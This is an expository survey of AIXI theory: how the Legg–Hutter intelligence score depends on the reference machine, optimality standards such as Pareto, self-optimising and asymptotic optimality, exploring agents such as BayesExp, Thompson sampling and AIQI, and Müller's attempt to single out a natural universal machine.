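Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's own score depends on the reference machine, using the dogmatic prior, which makes endless punishment likely after any departure from a chosen policy. For a given mixture ξ, a policy that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect minimiser into a perfect maximiser.

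No computable policy reaches either extreme exactly, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to the score of any policy. It only needs a table of what the other policy does in the first k steps, and can do anything after that. With γ = 0.95, a table covering 90 steps brings the two scores within 0.01 of each other.

Some AIXIs therefore score almost as badly as possible under ξ. Storing the first 90 steps of the reward minimiser for ξ in a table gives a computable policy whose score under ξ is within 0.01 of the minimum. We can choose a dogmatic mixture ξ′ whose AIXI imitates this policy so closely that their values differ by less than 0.01 in every environment, and hence also in the mixture ξ. The AIXI for ξ′ then scores within 0.02 of the minimum under ξ, although it has the highest possible score under ξ′.

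One can also keep AIXI fixed and rig the score, which is easier. Let a₁ be the first action of the AIXI for ξ. Define an environment ν where starting with a₁ leads to a reward of 0 forever, and starting with any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The mixture

ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ

is universal. Under it, this AIXI gets nothing from ν and at most ε from the rest, so its score is at most ε. Every policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. The proof needs no dogmatic prior and uses nothing about AIXI except its first action. There is one such environment for each possible first action, so even someone who cannot compute AIXI can list a few environments and be sure that one of them defeats it.

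In the other direction, any computable policy π can score within ε of the maximum under a suitable dogmatic mixture for π. AIXI and π then have nearly the same value in every environment, and therefore also in the mixture, where AIXI has the highest score. Leike and Hutter point out that π could be the policy of doing nothing.

The dogmatic mixture puts π near the top by lowering the scores of other policies. A policy that departs from π at the first step, for example, scores almost nothing. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, π itself scores the same under the mixture as under the original ξ, because the threatening environment behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π.

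A change of mixture can also open a large gap in the scale. Suppose that in an environment ν, starting with action α leads to a reward of 1 forever and starting with β leads to a reward of 0 forever. Under the universal mixture

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ,

every policy that starts with α scores above 0.999 and every policy that starts with β scores below 0.001. No policy has a score in between. (An agent that tossed a coin for its first action would score about a half, but policies here are deterministic.) Among policies that start with the same action, the order is the same as under ξ, with all differences a thousand times smaller. An agent that handles almost every environment brilliantly but starts with β therefore ranks below one that starts with α and then does nothing.

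### Legg and Hutter on the choice of machine

Legg and Hutter recognised part of this problem in 2007. They wanted a measure that did not favour any culture or species, and they thought universal computation was a suitable basis because every proposed model of computation had turned out to have the same power. They admitted that some bias remained. Changing the reference machine changes each environment's weight by at most a constant factor, which they described as some protection, but it can still change how agents compare.

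The protection is weak because, if complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, one agent's score can fall by a factor of up to 2^c while another's rises by the same factor. The scores alone guarantee that the leader stays ahead only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times the other's. That is a lead of more than four to one for machines one bit apart, and more than a million to one for machines ten bits apart. The weights in a score stay the same however long the agent acts, whereas in sequence prediction a long enough run makes the constant negligible.

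Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by limiting its number of states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also reported that the ranking of the simple agents they had considered, such as a random agent and a learner with a table of past rewards, was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. This judgement was based on a few examples and is consistent with the later theorems, which use clearly unnatural machines.

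They also replied to critics who thought the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out universal intelligence, saying that their score does not use the uniform distribution the theorem assumes. This is correct, but it shows only that agents need not all score the same, not which agent should score highest.

### A practical test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports a trial of the score on actual learning programs, using a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random programs, runs each one as an environment and averages the rewards that an agent collects. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

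For their test, Legg and Veness needed a language in which random strings of symbols are valid programs. They chose BF, whose eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, change the number at the pointer, read input, write output and form loops. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, and discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computation steps to respond to an action.

They expected a language like Lisp, which is built around lists, to favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog to favour environments governed by logical rules. A machine that resembled the real world would make the test more relevant to real problems, but it would be much harder to build, so they started with a very simple one.

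In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. A random agent came last with a score of zero. An agent that tracked the average reward of each action ranked just above it, followed by three versions of Q-learning (a method that estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation). MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter runs, but only MC-AIXI changed its place in the ranking, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn.

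The results were similar when Legg and Veness changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, swapped the positions of reward and observation on the tape, or let programs run for longer. This is fair evidence that small changes to one simple machine do not alter the ranking of ordinary learning agents, but it is weak evidence about very different machines. Legg and Veness accepted that problematic machines exist and called their result a single data point, but they were encouraged that BF was the first and only language they had tried.

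The sampled environments were reasonably varied. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. By about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers. If the researchers had used the machine in the table above and discarded programs that never respond, as they did with BF, over 99.9 per cent of their samples would have been μ.

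The test also pairs every environment with one whose rewards have the opposite sign. The first bit of each program determines which version runs, so the two are equally likely. An agent that ignores its rewards acts the same way in both and scores zero on average. Learning agents can still score above zero when choices are repeated, because they can tell from early rewards which version they are in. In a single round of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses before it receives any reward, so one-boxing and two-boxing would both score zero on average.

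Legg and Veness believed that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if they could first train on sample environments. Training would probably help an AIXI whose first action leads to permanent zero reward in the most heavily weighted environment, since it could practise there and learn to start differently. Training might not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which could keep following the policy that prior favours throughout training.

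### The score in 2026

The score is still used as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hutter and Legg, uses it to describe a continuum from human-level artificial intelligence to superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. AIXI is at the far end of the continuum, as an upper bound that real systems can only approach.

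Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. They need only a significant difference between the two kinds of system, not an exact value for either. But this difference also depends on the reference machine. If the machine gave half its weight to a trivial game that both systems always won, and almost none to anything else, their scores would be nearly equal.

The paper claims only that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward under a particular prior, not the highest reward in every environment. It notes that people often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem. It adds that the choice may matter in practice, and that the solution may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it.

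That theorem is reassuring about long-run prediction but not about scores, since the AIXI for one reference machine can score near the bottom on another. Training on interesting data could well produce a more useful agent, but whoever decides which data are interesting also influences which environments count most. Genewein and colleagues in effect allow for this when they discuss giving more weight to tasks that interest humans now or may in the future.

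### Does the interpreter make intelligence subjective?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a more radical conclusion from Leike and Hutter's results. He argues that software's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about how well a program performs is subjective unless it also covers the interpreter. He calls the idea of an intelligent program "computational dualism", comparing it to Descartes' idea of a mind separate from the body.

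A machine can do two different jobs. It can run the agent's program, in which case changing the machine may change how the agent behaves. It can also measure the complexity of environments, which determines their weights in the score. Leike and Hutter's results about scores depend only on the second job. A policy of doing nothing behaves the same way whatever machine is used to weigh environments, but changing that machine can move its score from poor to nearly the best possible. Specifying the agent's hardware would not settle how much each environment should count.

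Bennett proposes to describe an agent as part of its environment and replace simplicity with a measure called weakness. The more outcomes a rule allows, the weaker it is. Suppose 4 and 8 are correct answers to a problem, and 5 and 7 are incorrect. The rules "any even number" and "any multiple of four" both fit. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, "even" allows ten answers and "multiple of four" allows five, so "even" is weaker and Bennett would choose it, regardless of which rule has the shorter program.

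Bennett's formalism starts with a set of possible states of the environment. A fact is a set of states in which something is true, and a vocabulary is the set of facts that a particular body or computer can express. A task specifies some inputs, which are incomplete descriptions, and the correct ways to complete them. A policy is correct if the completions it allows for those inputs are exactly the correct ones. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence comes from choosing the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak policies, and then choosing the weakest correct policy. Real systems can't reach this bound because their vocabularies are finite.

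The measure avoids program length but still needs a prior. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely, arguing that any other assumption would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. This assumption is open to the objections that Sterkenburg and Grünwald raised against Wolpert's uniform distribution. It also depends on the vocabulary, which determines the set of tasks to count.

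It is also hard to see how a uniform prior could favour weaker policies under this paper's definitions. For fixed inputs, each policy is correct for exactly one set of outputs, the set it allows. If every combination of inputs and outputs counts once, all policies are therefore correct for the same number of tasks. In the number example, "even" is right about 10 if 10 is a correct answer, and "multiple of four" is right if it is not. Bennett cites earlier work for the claim that weaker policies are more likely to generalise, but that advantage would have to come from some further restriction on which tasks count.

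### Naming the distribution

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, accepts that general intelligence is relative and defines it only with respect to a stated family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The definition has nine requirements, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness. Breadth requires the agent to perform acceptably on all but a small share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

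An agent that fails some task can meet this requirement under one distribution and not under another. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5 per cent and an agent succeeds on every task the distribution produces. Moving 6 per cent of the probability to a task it fails disqualifies it. Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes can disqualify an agent, but the proof covers only changes larger than the tolerated failure rate. A smaller change is enough if the agent's failure rate is already near the limit.

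Majumdar's result is easier to prove than the results about universal machines because it allows a distribution that puts all its weight on one task. A universal prior has to give every environment in the class some weight, but Hibbard's machine shows that one environment can still determine the ranking. The Legg–Hutter score is consistent with Majumdar's view if one states the reference machine with every score.

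Majumdar also considers judging an agent without choosing a distribution over tasks, by the average score it can guarantee under every distribution. For a finite set of tasks, this is its score on its worst task. If the set contains only the ordinary predictor and the anti-predictor, this standard would favour two-boxing, which earns at least $1,000, while one-boxing may earn nothing. But Majumdar rejects worst-case standards for general intelligence because adding a single hostile task can change the result. If the set also includes an environment where two-boxing earns nothing, neither disposition guarantees more than $0.

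## Is there a standard of optimality that does not depend on the prior?

Some standards avoid prior weights by comparing policies one environment at a time, or by measuring only long-run performance. In the class of all computable environments, the standards that don't depend on a prior either exclude no policy, are impossible to meet, or require dangerous experiments. Such standards work much better when the class contains no traps.

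### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the two-step example where the same state comes up twice, the rule "always stay" is not Pareto optimal, because the rule "stay after a reward and switch after none" earned at least as much in all four tables and more in one.

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever positive weights its mixture ξ assigns to the environments. By definition, AIXI has the highest value in ξ. An agent that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one would have a higher value in ξ, because every environment has positive weight, so no such agent exists. Hutter considered Pareto optimality necessary for any agent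 that aims to be optimal.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the reference machine, but only because it is trivial. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that some rival is never worse than a given policy π and is better in one environment. The two must then choose different actions after some shared history h′, while rewards are still available. Now consider an environment that works as follows.

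- It first replays the percepts in h′, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent then takes the action π prescribes, it gives a reward of 1 forever.
- If the agent takes any other action, it gives a reward of 0 forever.

Here π does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption. If the two policies first differ at step 10 and the discount is 0.95ᵗ, they earn the same reward for nine steps, and π then gains an advantage of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. A program for this environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even when π is not.

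Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because π earns more than a rival in each one. Two-boxing earns more than one-boxing with the anti-predictor and less with the ordinary predictor, so each predictor is a buddy for one of the two policies. An agent that never does anything has buddies too, so it is as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Leike extends the proof to policies that act at random by rewarding an action that π takes with a higher probability than the rival does. He also notes that a buddy environment needs only finitely many states, so every policy is Pareto optimal in many smaller classes too. "Always stay" was not Pareto optimal in the four-table example only because that class had no buddy for it.

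Hutter also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. A rival may beat AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains can't exceed its weighted losses:

Σ w(ν) · [V(AIXI, ν) − V(rival, ν)] ≥ 0, summed over every ν in the class.

Suppose a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, which takes 20 bits to describe. Even if its value there falls from 1 to 0, it can gain at most about 0.001 in a 10-bit environment, which has 1,024 times the weight. Conversely, a loss of 0.001 in the 10-bit environment could offset a gain of a full point in the 20-bit one. The property therefore restricts improvements in simple environments much more than in complex ones, and the reference machine determines which environments are simple. The inequality is equivalent to the statement that AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score for its own mixture. Under a suitable mixture, an agent that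 does nothing comes arbitrarily close to satisfying it.

### Self-optimisation

Another approach is to ask whether a policy eventually does as well as an agent that knew the true environment all along. Write V\*(μ | h) for the highest value that any policy can achieve in environment μ after history h. The shortfall of a policy π is then

V\*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h).

A policy is self-optimising for a class if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class, even if another policy chose the actions in the history.

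Hutter's main theorem concerns Bayesian agents, which maximise value in a weighted mixture of whatever class they consider. (AIXI is the Bayesian agent for a universal mixture.) If any policy at all is self-optimising for a class, then so is the Bayesian agent, for every choice of positive weights. To see why, let p be a policy with small shortfalls throughout the class. No shortfall is negative, so the Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment μ, multiplied by w(μ), is at most its weighted average shortfall over the class. That average is at most the average for p, because the Bayesian agent has the highest average value. Dividing by w(μ) gives

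shortfall of the Bayesian agent in μ ≤ (average shortfall of p) / w(μ).

If p comes within 0.0001 of the optimum in all of 100 equally weighted environments, the Bayesian agent comes within 0.01. Different weights would change this bound, but the shortfall would still disappear in the limit. The weights change as evidence comes in, but with probability 1 the weight of the true environment does not tend to zero.

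Self-optimisation would be the guarantee we want if it applied to all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter point out that no policy is self-optimising for that class. No policy's average reward can approach the optimum in both environments of the heaven-and-hell pair.

According to Leike, the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's later statement of it did not make clear how the history is generated. A policy that learns by exploring usually approaches the optimum only on its own history. In that case, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent would do well if it took over from the explorer, but not that it would do well alone, since it might never explore enough to find the best actions.

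Leike considers combining the two by exploring for a while and then switching to the Bayesian policy, but the right time to switch depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, measure a policy's shortfall only along the history that the policy itself produces. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. A third version, "in mean", requires the expected shortfall at step t to tend to zero.

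For example, suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and its average shortfall tends to zero. But with a discount of 0.95ᵗ, its shortfall is at least 0.05 each time it pulls the bad lever, so it doesn't meet the strong standard in this environment.

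AIXI fails both standards, whatever its prior. Leike presents Laurent Orseau's proof. In an environment μ, a safe action always gives a reward of ½. An exploratory action at step t starts a period without reward, which lasts until at most 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left. The agent then returns to where it started.

Suppose AIXI took such trips infinitely often. At the start of each one, its true value would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. AIXI eventually estimates the value of its own policy correctly, so its estimate would also tend to zero. But μ is deterministic and consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight never falls below the initial w(μ), and AIXI must value taking the safe action forever at w(μ)/2 or more. It would not choose a trip it valued less, so it takes no trips after some step t₀.

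Another environment could be identical to μ up to t₀, after which the exploratory action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI never discovers the change, so it keeps earning ½ per step when it could earn 1, and its average shortfall tends to ½. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Unlike the failure under the dogmatic prior, it doesn't require badly chosen weights.

Lattimore and Hutter use a similar method against every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not. Let "up" give a reward of ½ and "down" a reward of 0, with a discount of 0.95ᵗ. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" six times in a row, because six steps carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Let T be a step after which the policy never does so again. A second environment is identical except that, after T, the sixth "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward of 1. Always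 choosing "down" then has a value of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, while the policy's value remains at most ½. Therefore, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, at least when the discount function is computable.

This argument can fail for a policy that acts at random, because there is no fixed T to build into the second environment. The policy's value is also an average over what it might do next, so a small chance of exploring lowers that value only slightly. For instance, if the chance of choosing "down" at step t is about 1/ln t, it tends to zero, but slowly enough that the policy still chooses "down" six times in a row infinitely often with probability 1.

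The weak standard is easier to meet, but Lattimore and Hutter prove two limits on it. First, no computable deterministic policy meets it in all computable environments. For each such policy, an anti-predictor environment runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses, so the policy earns nothing when it could always earn 1. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is generally this adversarial, but they add that an environment that is itself a learning agent could cause problems.

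The other limit concerns how far ahead an agent looks. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. For the discount 0.95ᵗ, 99 per cent of that weight always lies within the next 90 steps. For the discount 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond the next t steps, so the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. To find out whether a course of action brings reward within its horizon, such an agent may have to explore from step t to step 2t. If it does this infinitely often, its average shortfall does not tend to zero, but if it ever stops exploring, there is an environment where it misses the reward. So no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal in all computable environments under this discount.

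### Agents that keep exploring

Several agents meet some form of the standard, whatever positive weights or order they start with. The table gives the conditions for each guarantee.

| Agent | Guarantee | Environments | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | Weak | All deterministic computable ones | γᵗ |
| BayesExp | Weak | Any class that can be listed | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
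| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any class that can be listed | Any |
| Optimistic agent | Optimal from some step on | Any finite deterministic class | γᵗ |
| Inq | Strong | All computable ones, including random | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Strong, to within ε | Any class that meets a "grain of truth" condition | γᵗ, or faster decay |

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent explores in random bursts. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. The share of time it spends exploring tends to zero. In the first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts on average and takes roughly 100 exploratory actions.

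The true environment is somewhere on the list, so the agent can switch environments only finitely often. If it settled on a wrong environment whose best policy was far from optimal in the true one, some burst would eventually happen to follow the true environment's best policy for long enough to contradict the wrong environment. The order of the list affects only how long this takes.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates at each step how much information about its environment it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If that amount is above a threshold, which gradually falls to zero, it spends that whole horizon seeking information. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would.

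This is enough to overcome the dogmatic prior. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that departing from the dogma leads to hell expects to gain about 0.08 bits of information by finding out whether it does. Once the threshold drops below that, BayesExp explores even if AIXI never would.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts optimally for it over the effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike explains why this works by considering the different kinds of environment the agent can draw. If the drawn environment predicts higher rewards than the true one gives, the agent receives less than predicted, and that environment loses weight. If it predicts rewards that are too low, the agent may see no evidence against it while acting on it. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose best policies are nearly optimal in the true one, and the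 rewards it then earns are evidence against the pessimistic environments. Leike's full proof uses a different method, because in stochastic environments a lower reward than predicted may just be bad luck.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw for several steps. In one of Leike's examples, the agent keeps starting a fruitless detour, and halfway through, it would do better to turn back. With γ = 0.95, it infinitely often has a shortfall of at least 0.02 at that point.

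*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that uses no prior weights. Among the environments that fit its history, the agent picks the one where it could get the most reward, and acts optimally for that environment until new evidence contradicts it. In a finite class, this can happen only finitely many times. After the last contradiction, the agent gets as much reward as it would in its chosen environment, which is at least as much as any policy could get in the true one.

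Suppose this agent plays repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem and knows that it faces either the ordinary predictor or the anti-predictor throughout. The anti-predictor offers the larger maximum payoff, $1,001,000, so the agent begins by taking both boxes. If it gets only $1,000, it knows that it faces the ordinary predictor, and it takes one box from then on. The agent loses at most $999,000 by not knowing at the start which predictor it faces, however many rounds follow.

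Sunehag and Hutter can also limit the number of steps on which the shortfall is large. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall exceeds ε on at most

(number of environments) · ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

steps. For ten environments, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this is about 920 steps. The bound is useless for an infinite class. If the environments are random, the agent discards those that give its history a much lower probability than the best-fitting one does, and it might discard the true one by bad luck. With 11 environments and a cut-off at a thousandth of the best probability, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

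For some years nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that one can if its horizon is bounded. Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), is more likely to experiment when it expects the experiment to reveal more about which environment it is in.

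### AIQI, an agent without a model of the world

Most of the agents above work out which environment they are in and then plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which instead predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

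AIQI predicts with a weighted mixture, like Solomonoff's, but the members of the mixture are rules for predicting the agent's own future reward. The agent finds out whether a prediction was right only H steps later, so AIQI keeps N separate predictors, with N at least H, and uses them in rotation. By the time a predictor's turn comes round again, the result of its last prediction is known.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0 one can choose the settings so that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays at or below any level higher than ε. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the following settings are enough:

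- a random action no more than once in 2,000 steps on average (τ = 0.0005),
- predictions over 149 steps, rounded to steps of 1/2,000,
- 226 predictors in rotation.

The main assumption, which Kim and Lee call a grain of truth, is that each mixture includes the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's rewards in the true environment. This is hard to arrange because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which in turn depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee refer to a known solution that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

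Kim and Lee show that an agent with this guarantee also ends up nearly optimal under every weighted mixture of the class. Under any such prior, updated on AIQI's history, no other policy eventually has a value much more than ε above AIQI's. People who began with quite different priors would therefore come to agree that AIQI's policy was close to the best available from then on, though they might still disagree about whether its early behaviour had been sensible.

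AIQI is not self-optimising. If it takes over after another policy has been acting, it may learn to predict the rewards of that policy instead of its own.

### What the guarantees cost

Performance over any finite number of steps doesn't count under any of the long-run standards. An agent could do nothing for a million steps, then start Thompson sampling, and still be asymptotically optimal in mean. Yet if it discounts by 0.95ᵗ, the first 90 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. Leike points out this conflict between discounting, which gives more weight to early rewards, and standards that apply only in the limit. In a single round of Newcomb's problem, where only one action matters, one-boxing and two-boxing satisfy these standards equally well.

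Asymptotic optimality criteria also penalize disasters only lightly. The shortfall compares a policy with the best that is possible from the agent's current position, and in a trap every policy does equally badly. An agent that enters a trap at the first step therefore has a shortfall of zero from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of universal agents, concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good standard for general environments.

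Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to enter traps. Suppose there is a door that the agent could always open but never does. Some computable environment looks the same to the agent until the door opens, then gives a reward of 1 forever. To be optimal there, the agent must open the door. But an environment where the door leads to a reward of 0 forever looks the same beforehand, so the agent must open it there too. Leike concludes that in a class with traps of this kind, an agent either falls into a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

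With the AIQI settings above and two possible actions, AIQI takes each action with a probability of at least 1 in 4,000 at every step. If one of them always leads to hell, AIQI will eventually take it, on average within 4,000 steps. BayesExp is more deliberate, but Leike and Hutter note that it must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An asymptotically optimal agent that always had the means to blow up the sun, as in the LessWrong example, would eventually try it under any prior.

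The standard can also condemn a perfectly reasonable refusal to experiment. Suppose that one lever always pays 0.9, and that an untried lever pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. An agent with γ = 0.95 gives the first possibility a probability of 10 per cent. If it tries the new lever once and then uses whichever is better, its expected value is

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (0.95 · 0.9) ≈ 0.87.

This is less than 0.9, so the agent does better on average by not pulling the new lever. But if that lever does give a reward of 1, the agent falls short by 0.1 forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

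Leike describes a more extreme case, where a safe lever gives a reward of almost 1, one of n others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent uses the safe lever, while Thompson sampling tries n/2 of the others on average before it finds the best one. Thompson sampling is better by an asymptotic standard, because a small permanent gain outweighs any finite loss.

Leike considers asymptotic optimality the only prior-independent standard so far that some agents can meet and others can't, but he leaves open what a good standard would be. The dangerous experiments result directly from doing without a prior. Whether a door is worth opening depends on how likely heaven and hell are behind it, and under a standard that leaves out those probabilities, even the faintest chance of heaven is a reason to open it.

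### When no mistake is permanent

The results are much more favourable in a class without traps. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on the current observation and action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. An agent can then get from any state to any other, so no single mistake is permanent.

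Hutter proved that the Bayesian agent for a class of ergodic processes is self-optimising under any positive weights, provided its effective horizon grows without limit. His general theorem meant that he only needed to find one self-optimising policy for the class. His policy ignores everything before the current step. It acts at random for a while, estimates the probability of each transition, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. As the horizon grows, the random phase can become longer and still take up a vanishing share of the rewards that matter.

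For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and no discounting, he suggests exploring for about m^(2/3) steps. An agent with a million steps would explore for about 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent of its life. The resulting estimates are accurate to about one part in a hundred, ignoring constants that depend on the environment.

The horizon condition excludes the usual discount γᵗ but allows 1/k² and 1/(k(k + 1)). Under the second of these, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. In that larger class, finding a reward may take as much exploration as the horizon is long, even when the horizon is very long. The time needed to explore an ergodic process with finitely many states stays the same as the horizon grows, so exploration takes up a smaller share of the horizon.

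If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still trap a Bayesian agent in this class. The threatened punishment must eventually end, but with γ = 0.95, a hundred steps without reward leave a value of at most 0.006, so a punishment of that length deters the agent almost as well as one that lasts forever.

The theorem covers repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor's type never changes and each prediction concerns only the current choice. A Bayesian agent that considers only ergodic processes, and looks further and further ahead, will come to one-box with the ordinary predictor and two-box with the anti-predictor, whatever positive weights it starts with. AIXI with a dogmatic prior could go on two-boxing with the ordinary predictor forever. The ergodic agent avoids this because it gives no weight to environments where one-boxing leads to permanent hell. Leike stresses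 that the prior must be restricted in this way, because an agent that believes its environment might contain a trap can still fail when the true environment is ergodic.

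## Can one reference machine be singled out as natural?

The results about rigged priors all show that, for a given policy, some universal prior makes it look excellent or terrible. They depend on choosing the reference machine after the policy, which would be impossible if the theory specified one machine in advance. Each policy would then have a single Legg–Hutter score, and the ordinary predictor N and the anti-predictor N′ would have fixed weights.

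The named machine would still need a justification. Choosing a machine at random would also prevent rigging, but it would give nobody a reason to care about the resulting scores. Even a well-chosen machine would not fix the failure that Orseau found under every universal prior, where AIXI stops exploring too early. Leike and Hutter propose using their rigged machines as test cases that any good definition of "natural" should exclude.

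### Ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to justify a choice of reference machine by looking at how machines simulate one another. He starts with a machine like the one that prints a record of a million coin tosses when given the program 0 and otherwise runs an ordinary machine. This rigged machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to simulate the rigged one. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate.

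To get a ranking from this, he imagined a random walk from machine to machine. Once a universal machine has read its first bit, the way it treats the rest of the program defines a new machine. The first bits 0 and 1 give two such machines, at least one of which is universal. If both are, a coin toss picks the next machine. Otherwise the walk goes to the universal one. From the rigged machine, the walk goes straight to the ordinary machine, because after reading a 0 the rigged machine can only print the record. To get back, the walk would have to follow something like one particular string of a million bits.

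A stationary distribution gives each machine a share μ, with a total of 1, such that one step of the walk leaves all the shares unchanged:

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(the walk moves from V to U), summed over every universal machine V.

Suppose there were only two machines. At each step on the ordinary one, the walk had a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving to the rigged one, and it always returned on the next step. The ordinary machine's share would then be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. If all machines had such shares, Müller could have used them as weights to average the probabilities that the machines give to each string. The average would have been a universal prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

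Müller proved, however, that no stationary distribution exists. One proof constructs an endless series of machines, each of which usually leads to the next and occasionally to a fixed ordinary machine. The occasional exits keep every machine in the series universal, but their probability shrinks so fast that the walk may never take one. For example, if the probability of an exit is 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the walk has about a 0.58 probability of never leaving the series. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus, because each mostly simulates slightly modified copies of itself.

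His other proof uses symmetry. Suppose we rename two outputs of an ordinary machine, so that it prints the million-toss record whenever it would have printed "0", and vice versa. The record now has a very short program, but the new machine has the same place in the network of simulations as the old one. This is because any string of bits that makes one machine simulate another also makes the renamed version of the first simulate the renamed version of the second. There can be at most one stationary distribution, since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, and it would have to give a machine and all its renamed versions equal probability. But there are infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

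The symmetry argument also shows that this approach was unlikely to break the tie between policies. If machines that differ only by a renaming have equal shares, averaging over them gives every string the same probability. This is impossible for infinitely many strings, and with finitely many it gives the uniform distribution of the no-free-lunch theorems.

Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will face the same ambiguity, because the ambiguity comes from the choice of which objects the strings describe. Some restricted sets of machines have a stationary distribution, but renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set produces another set that works equally well, so the choice of set is also ambiguous.

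*Stationary algorithmic probability*, a follow-up note on the Alignment Forum, considers whether a different walk would help. Müller's walk penalises machines that are hard to simulate, but not machines that are bad at simulating others. Natural changes to the transition probabilities avoid his virus-like series, but the note reports a proof that there is still no stationary distribution.

One commenter thought the symmetry requirement was too strong, since the world needn't look the same to someone who starts with a needlessly complicated machine. This is reasonable, but measuring how complicated a renaming is already requires choosing a machine. Another commenter dropped the requirement that the shares add up to 1, and found that a machine could then rank near the top even if it was good only at simulating variations of itself.

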